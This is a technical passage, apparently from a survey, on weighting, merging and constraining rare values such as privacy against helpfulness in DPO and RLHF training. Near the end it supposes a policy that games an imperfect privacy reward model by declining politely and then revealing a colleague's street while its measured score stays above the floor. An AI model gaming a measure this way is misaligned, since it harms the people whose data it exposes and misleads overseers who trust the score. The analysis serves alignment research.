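Group DRO raises the weight of values with a high loss as training proceeds, even when that loss cannot fall any further. If 145 of the 500 privacy labels are wrong and the policy cannot tell which, its average privacy loss cannot go below about 0.60. Once the helpfulness loss is lower than that, group DRO keeps moving weight to privacy, although further training on the privacy labels can only teach the policy their errors.

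### Why weights can fade as training continues

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that importance weights can have almost no effect on a fully trained network. They trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs, but this effect had largely disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. Networks trained with different importance weights agreed on a test image about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point.

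In one test, which resembles the running example, they removed most of the images of one animal and weighted the loss to compensate. The networks still favoured the animal with more images.

The cause lies in the shape of the loss. Suppose a network can separate its training data, which means that it classifies every example correctly. It can then keep lowering the loss by widening its margins. For a large margin $m$, the logistic loss is close to $e^{-m}$, and a weight $w$ changes it to

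$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log w)}$$

A weight of 19 therefore has the same effect as subtracting $\log 19$, or about 2.9, from the margin. Training compensates by making the weighted example's margin about 2.9 wider than it would otherwise be, which nearly doubles a typical margin of around 3 but adds only about a tenth to one of around 30.

Earlier theory shows that, for linear classifiers, this process converges to the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. That boundary depends on the examples' positions, not their weights. Giving an example a weight of 19 is equivalent to including 19 copies of it, which doesn't move the boundary. Removing examples can move it, which explains why Byrd and Lipton found a lasting effect when they discarded images but not when they reweighted them. For the same reason, the effect of drawing the privacy pairs more often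 should fade as the effect of weighting does, while the effect of discarding helpfulness pairs should last.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) showed in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that when a linear model can separate the data, weights change the speed of training but not the solution it converges to. The weights' effect fades as training approaches that solution, and the remaining distance shrinks at least as fast as $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. This bound is half as large after a million steps as after 1,000. If a linear model can't separate the data, the weights have a lasting effect because they determine the solution on the part it can't separate.

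Even when some labels are wrong, reweighting may not change the solution a large network reaches. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5 percent of the training labels, their network memorised the wrong labels, still separated the training data, and again reached much the same solution whatever the weights.

### Regularisation, early stopping and other losses

The weights keep some of their effect if something stops the margins from growing. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, did this in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not, and this fits the theory because dropout doesn't penalise large parameters. Byrd and Lipton were not satisfied with L2 regularisation as a remedy, because the influence of the weights then depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty. A developer who wants privacy to count equally has no obvious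 way to work out how strong that penalty should be.

Stopping early also works, but 500 privacy pairs give the developer little data for deciding when to stop. If the developer holds back 100 of them to measure accuracy on privacy, an accuracy of 70 percent has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so most differences between neighbouring checkpoints would be noise.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that the problem is the loss, not the size of the network. They replace the exponential tail of the logistic loss with one that falls more slowly, such as $1/m$, where $m$ is the margin. The slope of a weighted example's loss is then $w/m^2$. A privacy pair with a weight of 19 therefore has the same slope as an ordinary pair when its margin is $\sqrt{19}$, or about 4.4, times as wide. With this loss, the weight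 fixes the ratio between the margins instead of their difference, so its effect lasts however long training continues.

Wang and colleagues show that, in a theoretical two-class setting with severe imbalance, the ordinary maximum-margin classifier can have an error rate of at least one in eight, while their loss can bring the error close to zero. The weight that achieves this is roughly the cube of the imbalance, or almost 7,000 for an imbalance of 19 to 1. That figure depends on their assumptions, but the result shows that inverse-frequency weights aren't automatically the right ones.

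They also trained image classifiers until the networks fitted every training example. When both losses were weighted, networks trained with the new loss were up to 9 percentage points more accurate than those trained with the standard loss. Discarding examples from the larger groups was a strong alternative, and stopping training early helped with both losses. The experiments used pictures of animals and faces, so they are only indirect evidence about preference pairs.

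### What this implies for DPO

DPO's logistic loss is one of the losses under which the effect of reweighting fades. The reference model does not prevent this, because $\beta$ only scales the margin in DPO's loss.

In practice, the weights keep their effect because preference fine-tuning is short. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. With extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas developers normally fine-tune BERT for three or four. DPO runs are similarly short. Corrado and colleagues, for example, made three passes through their data. Every pair starts DPO with a margin of zero, so a weight of 19 has its full effect on the first updates.

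Heavy resampling could make the privacy pairs' influence fade sooner. With equal sampling, the model sees each privacy pair 30 times over three passes' worth of training. The privacy margins may therefore become so wide that these pairs have little influence while the policy is still learning from the helpfulness pairs. The policy may also have memorised the privacy pairs by then.

Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a small test of inverse-frequency weights in a DPO-style loss. The task was to mark passages in patients' messages with categories such as shared decision-making, some of which are rare. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 77.9 percent after supervised fine-tuning, averaged over three measures of accuracy. Three epochs of preference training lowered the score to 72.7 percent without weights and to 74.7 percent with them. The weights therefore still had an effect after three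 epochs, but they recovered only about two of the five points lost. Keeping the model's confidence in correct words from falling helped much more, raising the score to 78.8 percent.

Weights have their strongest effect where annotators give the same comparison opposite labels, because no policy can fit them all. Suppose 95 percent of the labels on the address request favour giving the address and 5 percent favour declining, and each privacy label has weight $w$. In the formula for the optimal policy, the label odds change from 19 to $19/w$, so the reference model's odds of giving the address are multiplied by

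$$\left(\frac{19}{w}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model equally likely to reveal or withhold the address, a weight of 15 gives a policy that reveals it 91 percent of the time. A weight of 19 lowers this to 50 percent, and a weight of 25 to 6 percent. Real training stops before reaching these probabilities, so the change would be less abrupt. Still, a developer adjusting $w$ to reach a moderate compromise may find that a small change switches the policy from mostly revealing the address to mostly withholding it, or the reverse.

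### AutoMixAlign

Since the right weights are hard to guess, Corrado and colleagues let training choose them. Their method, AutoMixAlign, resembles group DRO but works with the excess loss, the joint model's loss minus the specialist's. After training the specialists, it trains the joint model $\theta$ on

$$\min_\theta \max_i \; \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{z \in \mathcal{D}_i} \max\{\mathcal{L}(\theta, z) - \mathcal{L}(\theta_i, z),\, 0\}$$

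where $\theta_i$ is the specialist for dataset $\mathcal{D}_i$ and $z$ is a preference pair. If mislabelled pairs keep both the specialist's loss and the joint model's loss at 0.60, the excess is zero and privacy gets no extra weight for losses that training cannot reduce.

The inner maximum clips the excess loss at zero, so once the joint model does as well as the specialist on a pair, that pair stops contributing to the updates. Corrado and colleagues intend this to prevent overfitting, assuming that the specialist's loss already corresponds to good performance.

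There are two algorithms for this objective. AMA-R, the reweighting version, takes each update in three steps:

1. Draw pairs from all the datasets at equal rates and compute each dataset's average clipped excess loss, $E_i$.
2. Multiply each dataset's weight by $e^{E_i}$ and rescale the weights to add up to one.
3. Mix in a small equal share for every dataset, then update the model on the weighted excess losses.

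Suppose helpfulness and privacy start with equal weights and have excess losses of 0.1 and 0.3. With the paper's settings, one update raises privacy's weight from 50 to about 54 percent. If the losses stayed the same, ten updates would raise it to 84 percent. Step 3 splits a tenth of the total weight equally, so with two datasets, neither one's weight can fall below 5 percent.

AMA-S, the resampling version, uses the weights as sampling probabilities. It divides a dataset's excess loss by its current weight before updating, to make up for datasets that seldom appear in a batch. Resampling saves computation because AMA-R keeps drawing pairs from datasets whose weights are close to zero. Both algorithms need about twice as many training steps as ordinary DPO, however many datasets there are, since the specialists together make as many passes over the data as the joint model does. For convex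 losses, the worst dataset's loss under either algorithm provably approaches the best achievable value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps.

### Three tests with different results for equal sampling

Corrado and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, an open language model, on three combinations of public datasets. The general chat datasets Chatbot Arena and UltraFeedback covered helpfulness, CodeUltraFeedback covered programming, and PKU-SafeRLHF covered harmlessness. The table gives average benchmark scores for each combination. "Pooled" means ordinary DPO on the merged datasets, and "equal sampling" means the same loss while sampling equally from each dataset.

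| Method | Chatbot Arena and code | UltraFeedback and safety | Chatbot Arena, code and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.1 | 31.9 | 39.2 |
| Pooled | 35.1 | 49.4 | 51.0 |
| Equal sampling | 35.5 | 53.2 | 45.0 |
| AMA-R | 41.8 | 53.5 | 54.4 |
| AMA-S | 40.2 | 53.8 | 53.2 |

With UltraFeedback and safety data, equal sampling worked almost as well as AutoMixAlign. Pooling the data hurt helpfulness. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a stronger model's, the pooled model won 6.90 percent of comparisons, compared with 6.66 percent for the safety specialist and 17.59 percent for the helpfulness specialist. Equal sampling raised the win rate to 15.51 percent, and nearly all responses on a test of toxic language stayed harmless.

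With three datasets, equal sampling made the model much worse at programming. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, the model scored 49.90 percent before training, 50.00 percent after pooled training, and 27.70 percent after equal sampling. On HumanEval, another programming test, the score fell from 54.88 to 37.80 percent. Equal sampling is therefore not a general solution, even when every dataset concerns something the developer wants.

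Further experiments on the same three datasets suggest why. Subtracting a specialist's fixed loss does not change the gradient, so excess loss without clipping trains the model the same way as ordinary loss. Comparing the published results can therefore separate the effect of clipping from that of the sampling rule.

| Sampling | MBPP, no clipping | MBPP, clipping | Average, no clipping | Average, clipping |
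|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 27.7 | 52.2 | 45.0 | 52.1 |
| Adaptive (AMA-S) | 48.6 | 55.8 | 51.4 | 53.2 |

Clipping the loss was enough to remove the damage on MBPP, even with equal sampling. This suggests that overfitting on the programming data caused the damage. Corrado and colleagues saw direct signs of overfitting in adaptive training without clipping, where the joint model's loss on the programming pairs fell below the specialist's within half an epoch. Once the loss is clipped, adaptive sampling adds only about one point to the average, so limiting how far the model fits each dataset may matter more than finding the ideal sampling shares.

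Each score in these comparisons comes from a single trained model, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. Corrado and colleagues name the datasets but don't report how many pairs each contains, so the gains can't be related to shares or counts. Models trained with weights fixed at their average from an AMA-S run scored 54.1 with reweighting, close to the 54.4 with adaptive weights, but only 50.7 with resampling.

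The dataset sizes are reported for one additional experiment, which combined 10,000 safety pairs with ten copies of a set of 250 programming pairs and treated each copy as a separate task. Equal sampling over the eleven tasks reduces the number of safety pairs drawn in one epoch from 10,000 to 1,136. AMA-R, which always samples this way, reached at most 90 percent harmless responses. AMA-S soon began to draw more safety data and came close to 100 percent.

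This result also shows that the effect of equal sampling depends on how the developer divides up the data, and nothing in the data determines which division is right. If the developer in the running example split helpfulness into nine criteria, such as clarity, accuracy and formatting, equal sampling over all ten values would give privacy 10 percent of the samples instead of 50.

AutoMixAlign has another weakness when a value has very few pairs, because it compares the joint model with the specialist on the pairs that both trained on. If the specialist has memorised 500 privacy pairs, its loss on them is very low, so the joint model's excess loss is large and AutoMixAlign trains it harder on the same pairs. The excess loss can then fall to zero without any improvement on new privacy prompts. Clipping stops the joint model from memorising more than the specialist did, but it doesn't correct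 the specialist's own memorisation.

### Dropping pairs on which the criteria conflict

Instead of changing the weights, a developer can leave out some pairs altogether. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single*, keep the pairs on which different criteria agree. They train a small reward model for each criterion and apply it to the pairs that annotators judged by other criteria. For a pair $z$ judged by criterion $k$, the preference divergence is

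$$\mathrm{PD}(z) = -\sum_{k' \ne k} \big[\, r_{k'}(y_w) - r_{k'}(y_l) \,\big]$$

where $r_{k'}$ is the reward model for another criterion, rescaled so that the criteria are comparable. The sum is positive if the other criteria on balance favour the response marked as worse. Zhang and colleagues keep the 30 percent of pairs with the most negative values and train on them with ordinary DPO. They also correct the reward models for a tendency to prefer longer responses.

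They tested this on UltraFeedback, labeling each pair by one of its four criteria, chosen at random. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B then beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, adjusted for length, using the version of the data in which 30 percent of labels conflicted with an overall judgment.

| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.0% |
| All pairs | 16.4% |
| Random 30% | 18.8% |
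| The 30% with the most conflict | 12.5% |
| The 30% with the most agreement | 24.7% |
| All pairs, relabelled by the average of the four criteria | 22.2% |

Selecting for agreement worked better than using all the data, even when every pair was relabelled with all four ratings. Training on the most conflicting pairs made the model worse, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers should discard such pairs.

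That conclusion could be harmful for a sparse value. Like the quality filter behind UltraMix, a reward model that favours helpfulness could remove many privacy pairs, in this case because the method treats their labels as conflicts. Suppose the helpfulness reward model scores the rejected response higher in 400 of the 500 privacy pairs, and the developer keeps 3,000 pairs in total. Only the other 100 privacy pairs are likely to survive, making up at most 3.3 percent of the new pool. The discarded pairs would be the more informative ones, because they show when privacy should take priority.

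The tests would hardly reveal such a loss, because AlpacaEval and the paper's five other test sets compare the overall quality of answers to general requests. By that standard, a pair that contradicts most criteria is likely to look like noise. The method suits criteria that are all imperfect measures of the same thing, as helpfulness and instruction following often are. It suits privacy less well, because privacy constrains helpfulness.

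*ParetoHqD*, by Gu, Wang and colleagues, tolerates conflict between values when selecting data. The researchers note that most responses in HH-RLHF get middling scores for harmlessness and helpfulness, while high scores are rare. Their method keeps responses on or near the Pareto front. A response is on the front if no other response scores at least as well on every value and better on at least one. The method then runs supervised fine-tuning on the responses closest to a desired balance of values. A response with the highest privacy score in the dataset would stay in the selection even if it scored poorly on helpfulness.

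But the comparison runs across all prompts. A correct answer about a spreadsheet formula may score high for helpfulness and, because it mentions nobody, 0.99 for privacy. It would then beat a careful refusal to find someone's address that scored low for helpfulness and 0.98 for privacy. A selection meant to protect high privacy scores could therefore contain few examples in which privacy was at stake.

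### Knowing which value each pair expresses

All these corrections, except rules that don't use value labels, require the developer to know which pairs concern privacy. With a pool of overall judgments, the developer has to estimate this, and errors in the estimate reduce the effect of the weights.

Suppose a classifier finds 400 of the 500 privacy pairs and wrongly marks 2 percent of the helpfulness pairs, or 190, as privacy. The developer then has 590 pairs marked as privacy and 9,410 others, and gives each marked pair a weight of about 16 so that the two groups have equal total weight. The true privacy pairs end up with 34 percent of the total weight instead of the intended 50. The 190 mislabelled helpfulness pairs have another 16 percent, and each counts about 16 times as much as a correctly labelled helpfulness pair.

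A pair can also concern several values. Fodeh and colleagues weight each example by its rarest category, so a pair that concerns both helpfulness and privacy gets the full privacy weight. This protects the rare value, but it also amplifies whatever the model learns about helpfulness from that pair.

### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

Reweighting cannot recover the missing information if each label shows only which response an annotator preferred. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) study annotators of several types, each with its own reward function. Like Siththaranjan and colleagues, they conclude that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the average reward. The argument also applies when the unknown is the value behind each label instead of the annotator's type.

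For example, suppose 70 percent of the labels for the address request are based on helpfulness and 30 percent on privacy, and each label follows the Bradley-Terry model for its own value. The table shows two possible situations. A positive score difference means that giving the address scores higher.

| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels for giving the address | 75% | 85.5% |
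| Privacy labels for giving the address | 25% | 0.5% |
| All labels for giving the address | 60% | 60% |
| Score difference for helpfulness | +1.10 | +1.77 |
| Score difference for privacy | −1.10 | −5.29 |
| Weighted average difference | +0.44 | −0.35 |

In the pooled data, the two situations look the same because 60 percent of the labels in each favour giving the address. Yet the average reward favours giving it in situation 1 and declining in situation 2, where the privacy objection is much stronger. A developer who knew the value behind each label could tell the situations apart. Without that knowledge, multiplying all the labels by any weight does not distinguish them.

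What DPO learns from anonymous data, as Siththaranjan and colleagues found for reward models, is a ranking by Borda count. Shirali and colleagues add that this ranking depends on which alternative responses the developer happened to sample. In one of their examples, two equally common types of annotator compare three responses:

| Response | Reward for type A | Reward for type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
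| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When response 3 makes up 2 percent of the sampled alternatives, DPO ranks response 2 above response 1, in line with the averages. At 4 percent, DPO reverses the order, although nobody's preferences have changed. Resampling or filtering pairs can therefore alter a ranking by changing which responses are compared, even if each value's influence stays the same.

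The same dependence can make DPO favour an answer that nobody values highly. In another example, one type strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. DPO favours medium summaries, although long and short ones both have a higher average reward. Shirali and colleagues found similar reversals in survey data from the Pew Research Center, including in 5,101 people's answers to a question about buying an electric car.

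Even knowing only that the same person labelled two given pairs helps a developer, because the way the two labels vary together gives some indication of how much preferences differ. Shirali and colleagues use this to derive an approximate correction to DPO. The equivalent for values would be to record when two labels apply the same criterion, even without naming it.

If every type labels every pair, there is a loss that leads to the policy with the highest average reward, given enough data. But it uses only the pairs on which all types agree, and Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss for direct optimisation can use the other pairs and still guarantee that policy. In the running example, the loss would ignore every address request on which helpfulness and privacy disagree. They conclude that to learn from those pairs as well, developers have to give up direct optimisation and train separate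 reward models, which takes more computation and storage.

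## Training values separately or setting a minimum for each

Reweighting changes how much the privacy pairs count, but the same updates still train the model on both values. A developer can instead train a separate model for each value and combine the results, or train one model and require it to reach a minimum score on privacy. Either way, the 95 to 5 split no longer determines the balance between the values, but having only 500 privacy pairs still limits what any model can learn about privacy.

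### Adding up the changes from specialists

Model merging combines specialists that share a starting model. Subtracting the starting parameters $\theta_0$ from a specialist's parameters $\theta_i$ gives its task vector, the list of changes that training made. The merged model adds these changes to the starting model with weights $w_i$:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i w_i\,\Delta_i, \qquad \Delta_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$$

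If the weights add up to one, the merged model is a weighted average of the specialists. Merging needs no further training, so the developer can try many weights with little compute.

Giving each specialist's task vector the same weight does not guarantee equal influence on the merged model. With batches of 128 pairs and one pass through the data, the helpfulness specialist in the running example takes about 74 updates and the privacy specialist about four. The privacy specialist has probably moved much less from the starting model, so its task vector adds less to the sum. The developer could give that vector a larger weight, or train the specialist for longer on the same 500 pairs and risk memorisation.

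Task vectors can also conflict. If one specialist raised a parameter by 0.02 and the other lowered it by 0.02, adding them with equal weights cancels both changes. Many merging methods therefore drop some of the changes before adding the rest.

### Merging compared with mixing

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared 12 existing merging methods with three ways of mixing data. They sorted ten public preference datasets into five groups: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness with honesty, and helpfulness with harmlessness. For merging, they trained one specialist model per group with DPO and combined the five. For mixing, they trained a single model on data selected from all ten datasets using fixed ratios, a reward model that scores several criteria, or Hummer, a method that limits conflict between datasets. They ran all experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct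 and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which had already been through alignment training.

They also proposed their own merging method, RESM, which treats each layer's changes as a matrix and splits it into directions ordered by size. It makes the directions from different specialists perpendicular, so that adding one disturbs the others less. It also gives more weight to specialists with unusually large changes and keeps more directions in layers where most parameters barely moved.

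The table compares RESM with Hummer, the best of the mixing methods. Helpfulness is an average over eight benchmarks, mostly of mathematics, knowledge and programming. Honesty is the percentage of answers without hallucinations. The last two columns give the percentage of harmful prompts that the model answered safely and the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that it answered. The paper averages these two percentages into a harmlessness score.

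| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safe answers | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 58.79 | 53.50 | 91.16 | 26.97 |
| Llama, Hummer | 60.35 | 55.60 | 92.10 | 50.11 |
| Llama, RESM | 59.62 | 58.20 | 89.92 | 69.27 |
| Mistral, before training | 41.70 | 62.17 | 78.07 | 74.68 |
| Mistral, Hummer | 42.50 | 62.05 | 81.85 | 75.28 |
| Mistral, RESM | 43.15 | 61.50 | 84.25 | 80.25 |

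Yang and colleagues report that RESM gains 2 to 5 percent over data mixing. Averaged over the three values, the relative improvement is 15.0 percent for RESM and 10.2 percent for Hummer on Llama, and 3.4 and 1.5 percent on Mistral. The 12 older merging methods did less well. On each model only three of them beat Hummer, and only TSVM did so on both. The Llama comparison may be unfair to merging, however, because the individual benchmark scores imply an overall gain of about 9 percent for Hummer instead of 10.2, which would put six of the 12 ahead of it.

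Most of RESM's advantage on Llama came from refusing fewer harmless requests. Its answers to harmful prompts became slightly less safe than before training, while Hummer's became slightly safer. On Mistral, RESM did better than Hummer on both measures of harmlessness, but both methods left the model slightly less honest than it was before training.

A merged model can score higher on a value than the specialist trained for it. The merged Llama model scored 58.2 on honesty, compared with 54.7 for the honesty specialist, so the other specialists must have contributed something useful.

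The experiment did not vary the number of pairs per value, so it does not show how merging would affect privacy. RESM's weighting could bring back the original imbalance. In each layer, it weights a specialist by its share of the total size of all the specialists' outlying changes. A privacy specialist trained for only four updates might have few or small outlying changes, and so get little weight.

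### Why AutoMixAlign points the other way

Corrado and colleagues reached a different conclusion with AutoMixAlign, whose adaptive mixing did better than plain averaging of specialists. Even so, in both studies a good mixture beat a simple average. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, plain averaging gained 7.4 percent on Llama and 0.04 percent on Mistral, less than Hummer on both models. The two teams disagree only about more elaborate methods, and they tested different ones. Yang and colleagues' three mixing methods all choose the data before training starts, whereas AutoMixAlign adjusts the mixture during training.

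The data differed too. AutoMixAlign's tests combined general chat, programming and safety, which mostly involve different prompts and skills. In the merging study, two of the five groups covered two values each, and Yang and colleagues observe that preference datasets tend to reward helpfulness whatever their main target. Models trained on similar data may be easier to merge than models trained separately for programming and safety.

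Tuning may also have favoured merging. Yang and colleagues chose each specialist from runs with four values of $\beta$ and two learning rates, while they tried three ratios for the fixed-ratio mixture. Plain averaging has almost nothing to tune, so it is easy for AutoMixAlign to beat. In both studies the researchers' own method came first. Comparing RESM with AutoMixAlign on the same data would be more informative than either result.

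### Reversing a value after training

If a task vector captures a preference for one value over another, subtracting it might reverse the preference without new data. Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) tested this in *Geometry of Values* on 12,000 moral dilemmas, mostly written by GPT-4o. Each dilemma sets two of three values (honesty, justice and autonomy) against each other. In one, a teenager must decide whether to tell their parents that a younger sibling is lying about homework. The model chooses between two options by answering only "A" or "B".

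Before training, Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters mostly picked whichever option came first. After fine-tuning on 3,200 dilemmas per pair of values, they chose the intended value more than 98 percent of the time on similar dilemmas. With supervised fine-tuning, they also chose it more than 90 percent of the time on a small set of dilemmas written by people.

Subtracting the whole task vector produced garbage, because the vector also contained what the model had learned about answering in the right format. Agarwal and Choudhury therefore separated the two parts:

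1. Take two models trained to opposite preferences on another pair of values, and average their task vectors. The preferences roughly cancel, which leaves an instruction vector $\Delta_{\text{instr}}$.
2. Remove from the original task vector whatever lies along $\Delta_{\text{instr}}$. The remainder, $\Delta_{\text{pref}}$, represents the preference.
3. Build the reversed model as $\theta_0 + \gamma_1 \Delta_{\text{instr}} - \gamma_2 \Delta_{\text{pref}}$, and choose $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ by testing many combinations on 400 further dilemmas.

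The larger model usually kept at least 96 percent of direct fine-tuning's accuracy, but it kept only 85 percent for one pair of values in Hindi. The smaller model kept at least 93 percent on justice against autonomy and at least 80 percent on the other pairs. Keeping 80 percent of a near-perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing would be right half of the time.

Combining preferences by adding their vectors failed. Adding a vector for honesty over justice to one for justice over autonomy should give a model that puts honesty over autonomy, but the results were close to random. The vectors were more than 80 degrees apart, so their directions were nearly unrelated.

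In the running example, reversal would help only if the developer had many labels that favor helpfulness over privacy on the same requests. The 9,500 helpfulness pairs are mostly about other things, and subtracting what the model learns from them would make its answers about spreadsheets worse. Choosing the two coefficients also took 400 labelled dilemmas, almost as many as there are privacy pairs. And the model's choice between two lettered options is weak evidence of whether it would write a discreet answer itself.

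### Combining policies instead of rewards

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, keep the values apart during reinforcement learning. Their method, PRISM, trains one "positive" policy for each reward and a single "negative" policy that learns to produce responses that fail on any of them. To choose each next token, PRISM combines the policies' logits, the scores from which a language model computes its probabilities:

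$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k\, z_k^{+} - \gamma\, z^{-}, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1$$

The developer can change the weights $\alpha_k$ after training. Adding logits multiplies probabilities, so a policy that gives an answer a very low probability can nearly rule it out. Suppose the helpfulness policy would reveal the colleague's address 90 percent of the time and the privacy policy 1 percent of the time. With equal weights and no negative policy, the combination reveals it 23 percent of the time, whereas averaging the two probabilities would give 45.5 percent.

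In theory, this method is closer to pooling than the paper's title implies. The derivation by Liang and colleagues shows that, without the negative policy, the ideal combination is exactly the best policy for the weighted sum of the rewards. Any improvement over pooling must therefore come from the negative policy or from easier training, and the theory of competing gradients would predict easier training.

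PRISM improved helpfulness and safety only slightly. On Alpaca prompts, Qwen2.5-3B scored 3.17 for usefulness and 3.65 for harmlessness with PRISM, compared with 3.03 and 3.49 when GRPO trained it on summed rewards. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the gains were 0.07 and 0.02. A DeepSeek model improved far more on science questions, scoring 17.8 points higher overall with PRISM than with the best rival method, largely because it learned the required answer format. PRISM's lead on these questions with Qwen2.5-3B was 0.6 points.

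PRISM's policies aren't fully separate either, because they share one language model and differ only in a short learned prefix. Updating any positive policy changes the shared parameters, so updates for helpfulness and privacy can still push those parameters in opposite directions.

### A floor instead of a weight

A developer may find it easier to say how much privacy is enough than how much privacy is worth. Constrained optimisation allows this by maximising one value subject to a floor $b$ on another:

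$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{help}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{priv}}] \ge b$$

The usual method turns the floor into a term with an adjustable weight $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier. Training maximises $\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{help}}] + \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{priv}}] - b)$ and updates $\lambda$ as it goes. In its simplest form, the update is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \kappa\,(b - \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{priv}}])\}$$

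where $\kappa$ sets the size of the steps. The multiplier rises for as long as the policy misses the floor and falls once the policy clears it. The table shows a hypothetical run with a floor of 0.80, a starting multiplier of 1 and $\kappa = 2$.

| Round | Privacy score | Distance below the floor | Multiplier after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 1.64 |
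| 3 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 0.82 | −0.02 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 0.84 | −0.04 | 1.60 |

The update does not include the number of privacy pairs. If training goes well, $\lambda$ settles where the policy just meets the floor. In simple (concave) problems, a fixed weight of that size would have produced the same policy, so setting a floor is a way to find the weight. If no policy can reach the floor, $\lambda$ keeps growing and training sacrifices helpfulness for privacy.

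Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, introduced this approach to language models. They collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a reward model on the first and a "cost model", which scores harm, on the second. They maximised reward while keeping average cost below a limit, which is equivalent to setting a floor on average harmlessness. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that Safe RLHF updated the multiplier by subgradient descent, a family of methods that includes the rule above.

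Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.1 to 2.5 percent, and people also rated the model as more helpful. Each round brought new preference data, and later rounds added prompts from red-teaming, so the improvement wasn't due to the constraint alone. A more direct test compared the constraint with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one value but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better but still did worse than Safe RLHF. Dai and colleagues tried no weights between 2 and 5, so a finer search might have narrowed the gap.

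*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (MOPO), by Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), applies floors to preference pairs without a reward model. The floor for each secondary value is a win rate, so the policy's responses must be preferable to a comparison policy's at least a fraction $b$ of the time. MOPO scored higher than PARM, a rival method that relies on users to state their priorities, on helpfulness (0.39 against 0.31) and humour (0.22 against 0.17), but lower on harmlessness (0.17 against 0.23).

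Suitable minimums are hard to know in advance, so MOPO periodically resets each one to a fraction of the score an earlier version of the policy achieved. This limits each drop, but the drops can accumulate. With a fraction of 0.9, a score that fell to its minimum five times in a row would end at 59 percent of its original value. A developer who needs a fixed minimum for privacy would have to set it by hand.

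Other methods apply the constraint without reinforcement learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes SafeDPO, which uses supervised learning instead. The paper also proposes a method that balances reward against cost as the model generates text, without changing the model's parameters.

### When a floor gives false assurance

The multiplier responds to the measured privacy score, so the floor is only as good as the measurement. Suppose a privacy reward model trained on 500 pairs approves 95 percent of acceptable responses but also 50 percent of unacceptable ones. If a fraction $a$ of the policy's responses is acceptable, the model approves

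$$0.95\,a + 0.50\,(1-a)$$

of them. This reaches 0.80 when $a$ is two thirds. The policy then meets an 80 percent floor although a third of its responses are unacceptable, and $\lambda$ stops rising. Further training can make matters worse, because the policy gains helpfulness by moving towards the unacceptable responses that the reward model approves. It might learn to decline politely and then name the colleague's street. The measured score would stay above the floor throughout.

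Estimation errors matter more for a value with a minimum than for the value being maximised. Agnihotri and colleagues explain that the main value needs estimates that rank responses roughly correctly, whereas a minimum depends on the estimated level itself. MOPO therefore applies its minimums to a deliberately pessimistic estimate, which it gets by reweighting the data against each value within a set limit. This protects against noise in the preference pairs, but not against situations the pairs leave out.

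Preference pairs fix only the differences between scores, so no particular score means "private enough". Dai and colleagues solved this in Safe RLHF by having annotators also label each response as safe or harmful, and training the cost model to put the boundary between the two at zero. The 500 privacy pairs have no such labels, so they don't show whether both responses in a pair are acceptable, or only one, or neither. Even with the extra labels, the Safe RLHF cost models ranked only 70 to 76 percent of test pairs correctly.

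A statistical guarantee does not solve the problem of sparse feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) trains a model under a stricter limit on harmfulness than it needs, then tests the model on held-out prompts. It accepts the model only if an upper confidence bound on the average harmfulness score is below the required limit, and otherwise returns no model. The chance of accepting a model that breaks the limit is provably at most a level the developer chooses.

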